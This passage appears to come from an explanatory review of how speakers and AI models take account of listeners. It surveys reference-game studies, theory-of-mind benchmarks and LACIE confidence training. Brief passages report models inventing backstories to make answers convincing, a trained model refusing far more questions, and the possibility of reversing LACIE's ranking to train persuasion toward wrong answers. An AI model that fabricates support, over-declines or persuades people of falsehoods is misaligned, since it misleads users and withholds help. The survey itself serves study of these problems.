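Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, put some speakers under time pressure to test when speakers use common ground, the knowledge they share with their listener. Speakers who could take their time relied on common ground, but speakers who had to start talking quickly did not. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to say without considering common ground, then check the plan for conflicts with it.

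*Pooling the ground* contrasts this view with Clark's, that speakers automatically adjust to common ground from the start. It also describes later models in which the partner's perspective is one influence among several, including the available words and the partner's abilities. According to *Stick or Switch*, "minimalist" accounts go further than Keysar's and hold that speakers adjust late, if at all. On these accounts, even a conceptual pact might not require reasoning about the partner. You may say "Martini" to Bob just because you associate Bob with the word. The University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* page describes experiments by Horton that support the idea that ordinary memory makes information linked to a particular partner easier to retrieve.

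What only the speaker can see can affect how they describe an object to a partner. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) had people in Ireland name objects for what they believed was a speech agent but was actually a set of recordings. For example, the target might be a small ring. On some trials both partners could also see a larger ring, so the word "small" was useful. On others only the participant could see the larger ring, so "small" didn't help the agent identify the target. Participants added "small" far more often in both cases than when there was no larger ring.

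The speakers seem to have described the scene mostly as they saw it themselves, with a modest adjustment for the agent. In the statistical model, their odds of saying "small" were about twice as high when the agent could see the larger ring (a difference of 0.68 in log odds), but the uncertainty interval runs from almost no difference to four times the odds.

Experiments that support early adjustment and those that support late adjustment may have tested different kinds of knowledge about the partner. A speaker who knows that her partner is a New Yorker can use that knowledge from the start of every sentence. But which ring the partner can see changes from one trial to the next, and a speaker in a hurry might not have time to check. If that's right, Isaacs and Clark's speakers and Keysar and Horton's speakers could both be typical. This explanation would also fit Ferreira's distinction between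 learned habit and trying out a draft.

### Speakers think they are clearer than they are

Speakers can correct a misunderstanding only if they notice it. For *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked people to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle," which leaves open who is on the bicycle. The speakers then estimated whether their listener had understood, and they consistently overestimated how often they had succeeded.

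Keysar and Henly also told some overhearers what the speaker meant, and these overhearers didn't systematically overestimate the speaker's success. Knowing the intended meaning therefore can't by itself explain the speakers' mistake, and it seems to matter that they were the ones speaking. Keysar compared their mistake to the illusion of control people have when they pick their own lottery numbers. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported that speakers who had received a warning still thought their intonation had conveyed the meaning. Speakers overestimated themselves more often with ambiguous grammar than with ambiguous words, perhaps because they realised that tone of voice can't tell a listener which sense of a word they mean.

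This also happens outside the laboratory, where mistakes can cause harm. The University of Chicago's *All research* page describes a study of hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify as most important the information that the departing intern considered most important. The interns still thought the handovers had gone well.

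The overhearer result suggests that chatbot builders might benefit from having something other than the speaker judge whether a draft will work. Researchers had already tried related designs with machines, although for other reasons.

### Early systems with a model of the listener

This section covers older systems. They are small, specialised programs that can't hold a general conversation, but they make the role of the listener model easy to see.

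In 2010, Srinivasan Janarthanam and Oliver Lemon described a spoken dialogue system for helping people set up a home broadband connection. The system could call a part by its technical name or describe its appearance, and it had to work out during the conversation which the user would understand. They trained it by reinforcement learning with simulated users. The task closely resembles the one Isaacs and Clark gave people, but with equipment instead of landmarks.

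The task is hard because several descriptions can be equally correct. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* gives the example of a zoo animal that a speaker could call "the Kenyan lion" or "the lion that weighs 102 kg". Both phrases fit only that lion, but a visitor who has seen a sign giving its country and not its weight can identify it only from the first.

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, built a system that chooses among candidate descriptions of a picture by testing them on a listener model. In one example, the target picture shows an owl wearing a hat and sitting in a tree. "The owl is sitting in the tree" identifies the target because only that picture has a tree, while "the owl is wearing a hat" is true but unhelpful.

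They first trained a speaker to write captions for single pictures, and a listener to match captions to pictures. The training captions were ordinary descriptions that nobody had written for a game. To describe a target, the system then took three steps:

1. The speaker proposed 100 captions for the target without looking at the other picture.
2. The listener model saw both pictures and estimated, for each caption, the probability that it would pick the target.
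3. The system chose the caption with the highest combined score.

The combined score was

(speaker's probability)^λ × (listener's probability)^(1 − λ)

with λ set to 0.02, so the listener counted for much more than the speaker. Giving the speaker no weight at all made the captions less fluent. Andreas and Klein were also concerned that the system might otherwise find strings that got the right response from the listener model without resembling human language. With the small weight, human raters gave the captions an average of 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as for the speaker alone.

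People then played the game as listeners. They picked the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% when the captions came from an earlier method and 64% when they came from the speaker alone. When the pictures differed by only one object, the figures were 68%, 58% and 53%. Guessing would get 50%, so captions from the speaker alone barely helped on these harder pairs. In development tests, accuracy rose with the number of captions proposed, from 66% with one to 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000.

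Andreas and Klein also tried to remove the slow selection step. They trained a new speaker on captions that the full system had chosen, hoping that it would produce good ones directly. It reached only 69% in development tests, against 83% for the full system, and barely improved on the original speaker. They suggested that the network was too shallow, or that most of its training examples were too easy for it to learn much from.

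Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, let the speaker learn its listener model while it was learning to speak. The speaker had a vocabulary of 200 words and received a reward when a separate listener program chose the right photograph. Its internal listener model learned to imitate that program's choices. The speaker proposed several captions and chose the one with the highest value of

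speaker's probability × (listener model's probability)^w

Liu and colleagues set the weight w to 0, 1 or 1,000, trained the speakers on sets of either similar or randomly chosen photographs, and measured the listener program's accuracy.

| Listener weight | Speaker trained on similar photographs | Speaker trained on random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 85% |
| 1 | 85% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 88% |

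Speakers with no listener model scored 81%, and captions written by people scored 92%. Some of the improvement therefore appeared even when the listener model did not influence the choice, and letting it do so added another two to five points. Speakers that consulted a copy of the actual listener program scored 87% and 89%, so the listener model was about as useful as the program it imitated.

Andreas and Klein's score with λ = 0.02 ranks captions in the same order as Liu and colleagues' score with w = 49. Both projects therefore did well with a listener weight far above the 1 in Nguyen's bounded pragmatic speaker. In the made-up example of the scan, "worth checking" got 50% and the explicit sentence got 37.5%. Raising the listener's weight to 2 would give the explicit sentence 75% and "worth checking" 22%.

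Giving the listener model a heavy weight helps only to the extent that the model predicts how real listeners interpret words, though. Liu and colleagues' speakers succeeded with the same kind of program that had rewarded them in training, so their results don't establish that people would understand the captions better. Andreas and Klein's test with human listeners is much better evidence that the method works.

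### Current models that each know part of the answer

Modern language models write far better sentences than these systems did, and recent tests make the game harder by splitting the necessary information among several players. In *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three "directors" each see one side of a block structure, and a "builder" has to assemble it from their instructions. The builder can see the board but not the target structure. Language models play all four roles in text.

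A single GPT-5.4-mini builder that saw all three views finished with 93% of the blocks in place. When three directors had to give the instructions, only 46% were in place after 20 turns, even though every player could still see all the views. This drop overstates how much having to communicate hurts performance, because the lone builder also received a list of correct moves at each step. When the views were private again, teams with a GPT-4.1-mini builder did worse still, typically raising the share of blocks in place by only six to eight percentage points from where it started.

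The researchers then told the builder to ask whether each message was accurate, relevant, clear and sufficiently informative, following Grice's maxims. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, this raised the gain from 5.8 points to 8.7, an increase of borderline statistical significance. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, it made little difference (7.9 against 8.4). VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer directors already worded their instructions so that a builder that took them literally could follow them. That's possible, but the differences are small for a sample of 40 games per condition.

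The advice also helped only when the builder had a tool that estimated how much each instruction would advance the goal. Without the tool, the GPT-4.1-mini team made no progress. A chatbot has no such tool for finding out what its user means.

Inaccurate instructions did more damage than any other breach of the maxims, followed by irrelevant ones, such as a director demanding changes to a wall that was already complete. Long-windedness hurt the GPT-4.1-mini builder but had no clear effect on the GPT-5.4-mini one, and giving two instructions at once hardly mattered. A capable listener can apparently understand a clumsily worded message but can't recover information that the speaker got wrong. The order might be different for people in distress, and the experiment was designed to put little emphasis on irony, metaphor and other social nuance.

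VanderHoeven and colleagues collected 6,201 examples from earlier games, each pairing the instruction that the builder had acted on with a weaker one from the same turn. They used these examples to train directors based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to prefer the instructions that the builder had acted on. After this training, the builder failed less often and made more correct moves, and the results were comparable to those with GPT-5.4-mini directors.

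Nath and colleagues used the same building task to compare 15 models as directors, with GPT-4o-mini always as the builder. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest progress score, 0.675 out of 1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.631, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285. The eight open models averaged 0.525, compared with 0.387 for the seven proprietary models.

Yet the proprietary models wrote better messages by the study's standards. An automatic grader judged whether each message added something new, used the director's unique view and acknowledged disagreements with the others. The proprietary models averaged 0.642 and the open models 0.502.

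Nath and colleagues trace the discrepancy to what they call correction spirals. Directors who paid close attention to their own side of the structure asked the builder to remove more blocks, sometimes before the board contained any mistakes. Three directors could each want a different block removed, so the team used up its 20 turns undoing work. Across the 15 models, excessive removals accounted for about 61% of the variation in progress. This is a correlation in a small sample, and a stronger builder than GPT-4o-mini might have ignored the bad requests. Still, grading messages individually would have ranked the wrong group of models higher.

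### Failing to settle on a name

Language models have also had trouble understanding the kind of shortened descriptions that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark saw people use. Ten pairs of students matched pictures of dogs and baskets without errors, using about half as many words by the second round. Wang and colleagues gave the transcripts to seven models that can process images and had them match the same pictures. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got between 46% and 77% right, and none of the seven improved consistently as it read more rounds.

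Some of these errors may be failures of vision, since changing the order of the pictures affected the models' answers. But models have similar problems when they give the descriptions. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, which found that models don't spontaneously make their own language more efficient over a conversation. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) reviews further studies in which models failed to shorten their descriptions or reuse ones that had worked. In one of these, which tested models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of models did not form conventions as pairs of people do. All the models named in these studies now have successors, which may do better.

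A chatbot that changes its terms risks confusing the user as well as wasting words. In one experiment that Wu and Cai review, people found a new expression for a familiar object harder to understand when it came from the partner who had established the old one. A listener who expects a pact to hold may look for a reason the speaker has broken it. If a chatbot calls the same thing a "spot" in one message, a "nodule" in the next and a "finding" after that, the frightened user could reasonably wonder whether she now has three things to worry about.

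## Question-based tests of theory of mind and pragmatics

In a reference game, the speaker has to choose words that let the listener identify the intended object. Researchers can also test a model by describing a situation in writing and asking questions about the people in it. These tests are easy to run and score, and much of the debate about theory of mind in language models relies on them.

### False beliefs

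In a typical false-belief question, Anna leaves her scan report in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, her brother moves it to a box. Where will Anna look for it when she gets back? The answer is the drawer, because she didn't see her brother move the report. Anyone who answers "the box" has confused where the report is with where Anna believes it is. Children learn to answer such questions between the ages of three and five, as Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues explain in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026). They learn to answer questions about what one person thinks another person believes later, by the age of six to eight.

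Michal Kosinski reported that language models did well on false-belief questions, and Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 that trivial changes to the stories made models fail. For example, if the drawer and the box are made of glass, Anna can see the report as soon as she walks in, so she will look in the box. A model that has only learned the usual answer to stories like this will still answer "the drawer". In the studies that Holl-Etten and colleagues review, GPT-4 got roughly 70% to 97% of simple false-belief questions right, but small changes could lower its score considerably. The models in that dispute date from 2023 or earlier.

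Even a model that passes every version has only stated what somebody believes. A speaker also has to do something with the answer.

### Stating a belief and using it

SimpleToM, a set of test questions that Yuling Gu and colleagues released in 2024, measures the two abilities separately. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions with two options each: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The 1,147 stories avoid words like "thinks" and "sees", so the model has to infer that shoppers can't look inside a closed can.

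Leading models of the time got more than 95% of the awareness questions right, but fewer than half of the behaviour questions and fewer than a quarter of the judgement questions. Guessing would get 50%, so the errors were systematic. The models seem to have predicted and judged Mary's behaviour as if she knew about the mould.

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), gave the same questions to three fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025. They call questions about what a person knows or feels explicit, and questions about what follows from it applied. Then:

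explicit-to-applied gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 63.6 |

The gap combines results on behaviour and judgement, which hides an odd pattern in GPT-oss-20B's answers. The model always identified the person as unaware and usually predicted her behaviour correctly, but nearly always judged her action unreasonable. The question's wording may partly explain this, since buying mouldy crisps is in one sense a bad idea even if the buyer doesn't know about the mould. Still, a chatbot with this tendency might criticise a user for ignoring a symptom she couldn't have recognised.

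A gap near zero can mean that a model does well on both explicit and applied questions, or badly on both. GPT-oss-20B had two similarly low scores on another benchmark, OpenToM, with 35.1% on questions about characters' attitudes and 35.9% on questions that required several steps of inference. The attitude question that Saxena and colleagues give as an example has three options, so 35.1% may be barely better than guessing. A developer could also shrink the gap by making a model worse at recognising beliefs. Saxena and colleagues therefore report both accuracies alongside the gap.

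They also tried to close the gap, most simply with a reminder. The model first answered the awareness question, and the researchers then placed its answer before the behaviour question. This raised Llama's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, whereas telling it to think step by step raised it only to 32.7%. Gu and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which went from 49.5% to 82.8% with a reminder. These models apparently had the relevant fact available but didn't use it until it was in the prompt. If so, a line of hidden reasoning such as "she doesn't know that most spots are harmless" might improve a chatbot's reply more than a general instruction to think carefully.

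The improvement was uneven, though. With the reminder, Llama's judgement score rose only to 34%. Showing it one solved behaviour question raised its behaviour score to 66% but lowered its judgement score to 14%. Adding brief extra training on solved questions to the reminder improved the three models' overall scores by a further 1.3 to 5.5 points. Saxena and colleagues tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters, so their results don't show how large the gap is in leading models.

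### Whether one theory produces the answers

The gap would make sense if a model had no single account of how beliefs and wishes lead to actions, only separate habits for separate kinds of question. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), a Yale group, tested this directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a real theory of mind should be coherent (it combines beliefs, wishes and costs systematically), abstract (it applies equally well to new subject matter) and consistent (it gives compatible answers whether one reasons from beliefs to actions or from actions to beliefs).

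Their first stories put a character in a room with a closed box nearby and a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The researchers varied the contents, what the character believed about them and which fruit he liked, which gave 243 combinations, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. Its predictions agreed better with a rule-based model that used beliefs, preferences and distance than with versions that left out some of these factors. This is some evidence of coherence, although the task was easy because the box was the right answer 85% of the time.

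They then moved the same puzzle to a film festival. The two containers became screenings starting in 5 and 90 minutes, and the fruit became action and romance films. Every fruit story had a film story with the same logical structure, so a model with an abstract theory should treat the two stories alike. GPT-4o's predictions for the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The beliefs it inferred from actions correlated fairly well across settings (0.78), but the wishes it inferred hardly did (0.18). It also failed the consistency test within each setting, because the beliefs and wishes it inferred from an action did not reliably lead it to predict that action.

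Waiting 85 minutes for a film may not be the same sort of burden as walking 50 steps, and Muchovej and colleagues deliberately avoided using people's answers as the standard, so it's unclear how close to 1 a person would score. They also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. For that model, at least, the result suggests that predicting well how a frightened user takes a remark about her scan would be weak evidence that it can predict how she takes one about her tax bill.

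### Separating what you know from what they know

A listener model also has to leave out what the speaker knows but the listener doesn't. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game based on Schelling points, which are options that stand out enough for people to converge on them without communicating. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they pick the same word.

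In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know the other's profession, they should pick "stitches", which suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but not the reverse, they should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this.
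- If neither knows the other's profession, they should pick "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

The instructions state these facts outright, including what each player knows about the other's knowledge. Each of 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination of 10 scenarios, three states of knowledge and three prompt styles, for a total of 1,260. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others were open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters, some from 2024, and they succeeded in only about 20–30% of games when just one player knew the other's profession.

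When neither player knew, nearly every model failed unless prompted to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. The models usually picked the word that suited their own profession. People sometimes make a similar mistake, like the speakers who said "small ring" because of a larger ring that only they could see. In many of the failed games, the model's written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the model still chose the wrong word.

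Ten scenarios is a small sample, and nobody has yet measured how well people do on them. A human surgeon who knows nothing about their partner might easily pick "stitches" too. The third condition is still close to the usual situation of a chatbot and a new user, where neither has much information about the other.

### Noticing that the user is mistaken

None of these tests involves someone asking for help. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 cases in which a user asks for help based on a false belief. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it won't help. In another, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding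 egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot that way.

The researchers compared two ways of asking for a solution: just asking the model to help the user, and telling it to infer the user's beliefs and background first and use them in its solution. Another language model scored the solutions against checklists, and its scores matched human experts' on 83% of a sample. The table gives solution scores out of 100, averaged over cases about software, culture, education and personal preferences.

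| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer beliefs first | Same, after ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

Even these 2026 models fail to use what they can infer, so scale hasn't eliminated the problem. As with Llama and the mouldy crisps, a specific instruction worked where a general one didn't. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning brought GPT-5.6-Sol only to 26. Giving models belief and background notes that belonged to a different user made their solutions worse on average, so the benefit depended on the content of the notes, not just the extra text.

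Performance improved most when models were given more of the conversation. Many of the failures in the first two columns may therefore come from having too little evidence about the user, and a chatbot could get more by asking a question. BASIS also contains only users who are wrong, so an assistant that doubted everyone might do well on it but frustrate users who are right, such as a programmer who really is missing a package.

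Mistaken requests seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding assistants, and judged that about 47% of instructions were incomplete or incorrect for the task. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

Training can raise scores on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inferring the user's belief and background as well as for its solution. With ten turns of conversation, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points, depending on the domain. The training cases came from the same sources as most of the test cases. The counselling experiments address the separate question of whether practice on such tests helps in live conversation.

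### Judging wording and producing it

What people believe also affects what their words mean. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, give the example of someone asking "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, this is a request, and a helpful listener will mention the problem. If both people know about it, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker may really be asking whether the window still opens. Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulated scenes of this kind with GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even when they tested it in November 2024. They had it choose what the listener would do next, rather than asking it what the words meant. The model often chose actions that didn't fit what the characters believed.

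Most tests of pragmatics put the model in the listener's position, where it interprets or rates somebody else's words. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether models that judge wording well also produce good wording. Their first task used questions with false presuppositions, which take something untrue for granted. The standard example is "How old is the current king of France?", but a user who asks "What treatment will I need for my cancer?" without having been diagnosed also presupposes something false. A good answer corrects the assumption. In the second task, models chose between words such as "the" and "a", or judged somebody else's choice. In the third, they completed or checked a logical conclusion.

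Many of the 14 models were better judges than speakers. On one set of loaded political questions in German, Mistral-7B corrected the false assumption only 2% of the time but classified over 30% of answers correctly. That comparison favours the judge, because the judging prompt stated the false assumption, while the speaker had to spot it unaided. The word-choice task is fairer because it gave the speaker both options, and Qwen-3-14B was still 56 percentage points more accurate as a judge on that task.

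The strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), did not follow this pattern. They always chose the right word but were 14 and 18 points less accurate, respectively, when judging. On the logic task, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Claude's logic scores mean little because only 5% of its judgements followed the required format.

A model that did well on an item in one role didn't reliably do well on it in the other, either. With one set of loaded questions, GPT-4o gave a good answer to 97% of the items it had judged correctly and 3% of the rest, but in the word-choice task the pattern was reversed, with corresponding figures of 64% and 100%.

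### Can a model be its own listener?

A developer could have the chatbot itself predict how the user would take each draft, instead of using a separate listener model. This can help only if its predictions contain something that its first draft didn't already reflect. Sieker and Zarrieß's results suggest that smaller models often have room to improve this way. When GPT-5 chose between "the" and "a", checking its choices could only have made them worse.

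Predicting what someone will take wording to mean differs from judging whether it is appropriate, and *On the Same Wavelength?* comes closer to testing that prediction. In its guessing game, the speaker sees a scale such as hot (0) to cold (100) and a target such as 75, then gives a clue, for example "early winter". The listener uses the clue to guess the number. The study used 100 such problems and 708 human participants. The best models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed nearly as accurately as people did, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses.

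But the models' guesses clustered much more tightly than people's. A listener model with this fault could predict quite well how the average reader would interpret "worth checking", while giving almost no weight to the possibility that the phrase terrifies a particular reader.

Qwen3-32B then acted as its own listener. For each target, it chose among 32 of its own clues, much as Andreas and Klein's system chose among captions. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better.

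| Source of the clue | Qwen3-32B guessing | People guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 14.4 | 15.5 |
| First answer, with listener check | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, with listener check | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Written by people | 9.9 | 9.0 |

Checking the clues helped human listeners, but only about half as much as it helped when the same model did the guessing. The checked clues beat human-written ones when Qwen3-32B was the listener, but the human-written clues were still clearly better when people were listening. So a model can usefully choose among its own drafts by simulating a listener, but it shouldn't also evaluate the result. Keysar and Henly's speakers similarly overestimated how well listeners understood them.

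### Knowing about listeners from outside the conversation

Some of these tests also measure social knowledge that matters in sensitive conversations. In one story from the Faux Pas Test, Sarah spills coffee on a new dress and tells Helen, "I was going to wear this to your party!", but the party was meant to be a surprise. Test-takers must say whether anyone said something awkward, why it was awkward and how Helen felt. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4 in November 2023, and it came close to human accuracy.

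However, the first question suggests that somebody may have blundered, and the story contains most of what the model needs to explain why. In a conversation, the chatbot is the one about to make the remark, nobody warns it that the remark might hurt, and the user may never mention the fact that makes it hurtful. Finding out what the other person believes is another skill, which one of the persuasion experiments tests. A high score on written questions is therefore evidence that a model knows a lot about listeners, but not that it treats its own listeners any better.

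## Training a model on whether listeners believe the right things

Developers can also reward a model directly for what a listener ends up believing. Researchers have mostly started with a belief that is easy to check, namely whether the listener thinks an answer is right.

### How people judge an answer

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question has to judge a chatbot's reply partly by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people in the United States read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that the model had answered each one correctly.

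The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, meaning the probability each model assigned to its own answer. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that readers didn't get from the explanations.

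In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in whether they began with words like "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged the model's reliability better when the wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers found this afterwards, by keeping only the judgements where wording and internal confidence happened to match. Participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate.

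For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. On average, participants relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. When GPT-4o used such wording on a separate set of exam questions, it was wrong about 15% of the time. Participants relied less on hedged answers, but the same people relied on them more in Japanese than in English.

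Even within one language, a hedge covers a range of confidence levels. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase might express. English speakers gave ranges that averaged 23 percentage points.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people spent 50 rounds using an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. The frightened user has one scan and may wait months for the next, so she can't learn this way.

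### How LACIE works

LACIE, the 2024 method of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, trains the speaker to sound as reliable as it is. It is the clearest early example of training on a listener's beliefs, and it builds its training data as follows:

1. A speaker model, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Its instructions are to show how confident it is and why.
2. A program checks each answer against the answer key.
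3. The program replaces the answer with a blank, and a listener model estimates the probability that it would accept the response from its phrasing alone.
4. Responses that score above 0.66, the median in the training data, count as accepted.
5. The program ranks pairs of responses to the same question.

Hiding the answer matters because the listener model otherwise accepted most answers it had generated itself, even when instructed to ignore what it knew.

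One question was which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". The right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. The responses and probabilities below are made up.

| | Response | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It was *Dangerous Minds*, no question." | 0.92 | Correct, accepted |
| B | "Maybe *Dangerous Minds*? I'm guessing." | 0.25 | Correct, rejected |
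| C | "Definitely *Batman Returns*. I remember seeing it in the cinema." | 0.88 | Incorrect, accepted |
| D | "Possibly *Batman Returns*, but I don't know her films." | 0.20 | Incorrect, rejected |

A and D tie for best, B comes next and C is last. The four responses make six pairs, and all but the tied pair can be used for training.

D ranks above B, even though D is wrong and B is right, because the ranking rewards the accuracy of the listener's belief about the answer. Someone who hears D is right to doubt the answer, while someone who hears B doubts an answer she should have believed.

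Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept equal numbers of the five kinds of pair, 13,785 in all, and used them for direct preference optimisation. For a preferred response a and a worse response b, this method minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

As in the earlier equations for human feedback, π is the new model, π₀ is the original, and β controls how far the new model may move from it. σ turns any number into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the new model favours a over b more strongly than the original did.

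After training, the speaker has no answer key or listener to consult, so to do well it has to connect how sure it sounds with how likely it is to be right. Some evidence suggests it does. Before training, Mistral-7B was right on only 33% of the questions it later declined to answer, compared with 62% of those it later answered. It learned to decline even though none of its training examples did so.

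### What LACIE changed

The table shows how well the listener model's acceptance probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same measure as Steyvers and colleagues. "Correctness only" means preference training that favoured right answers over wrong ones and ignored the listener. The chat versions had already been trained to follow instructions.

| Speaker | Before training | Correctness only | LACIE |
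|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B chat | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

LACIE beat correctness-only training in every row, though only narrowly for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. These models are old now, but the comparison is still useful because it suggests that including a listener in training helps more than using the answer key alone. The drawback was that the trained Mistral-7B declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%. Its overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, although its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed at about 60%.

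The listener in these tests was the same model as in training, so the speakers might have learned its quirks. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore also tested the speakers with human listeners. Five annotators judged two answers to each of 100 trivia questions, one from the original Mistral-7B and one from the LACIE version. The instructions presented the answers as coming from a teammate in a trivia game. After the researchers removed cases where the annotator already knew the answer, 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the LACIE version remained.

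The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the LACIE version, which is 47% fewer. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 and 30. This is encouraging, but the test was tiny. Annotators also had to pass a short screening that included confident and plainly unconfident answers, with the correct decision on each fixed in advance. This probably selected people who respond to tone much as the listener model does. The human test also didn't include a model trained only on correctness, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the listener.

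The effect carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral-7B's answers were truthful 27% of the time before training, 39% after correctness-only training and 55% after LACIE. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90% with LACIE, partly because "I don't know" counts as truthful but uninformative.

### Why bluffing doesn't pay

If the only goal were for the listener to accept the answer, accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers would tie for best, and training would push the model to sound certain about everything. Rewards based on users' approval carry a similar risk. LACIE's ranking makes persuading the listener of a wrong answer the worst possible outcome, so a speaker that gets better at predicting what people find convincing benefits only when it is right. This protection comes from the ranking, not the listener model, and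 a developer who reversed the ranking could use the same listener to train a model to persuade people of wrong answers.

The ranking also checks only whether the listener is right about the answer, so it can reward a false claim that supports a correct answer. If C had given the correct answer, *Dangerous Minds*, its invented memory of going to the cinema would have made the listener more likely to accept that answer, and the ranking would have favoured the response. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that language models often support their answers with made-up backstories.

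The ranking also doesn't account for how the listener feels. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered correctly with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers acknowledge that users may find such responses off-putting, and they left politeness for later work.

### Scoring how strongly the listener believes

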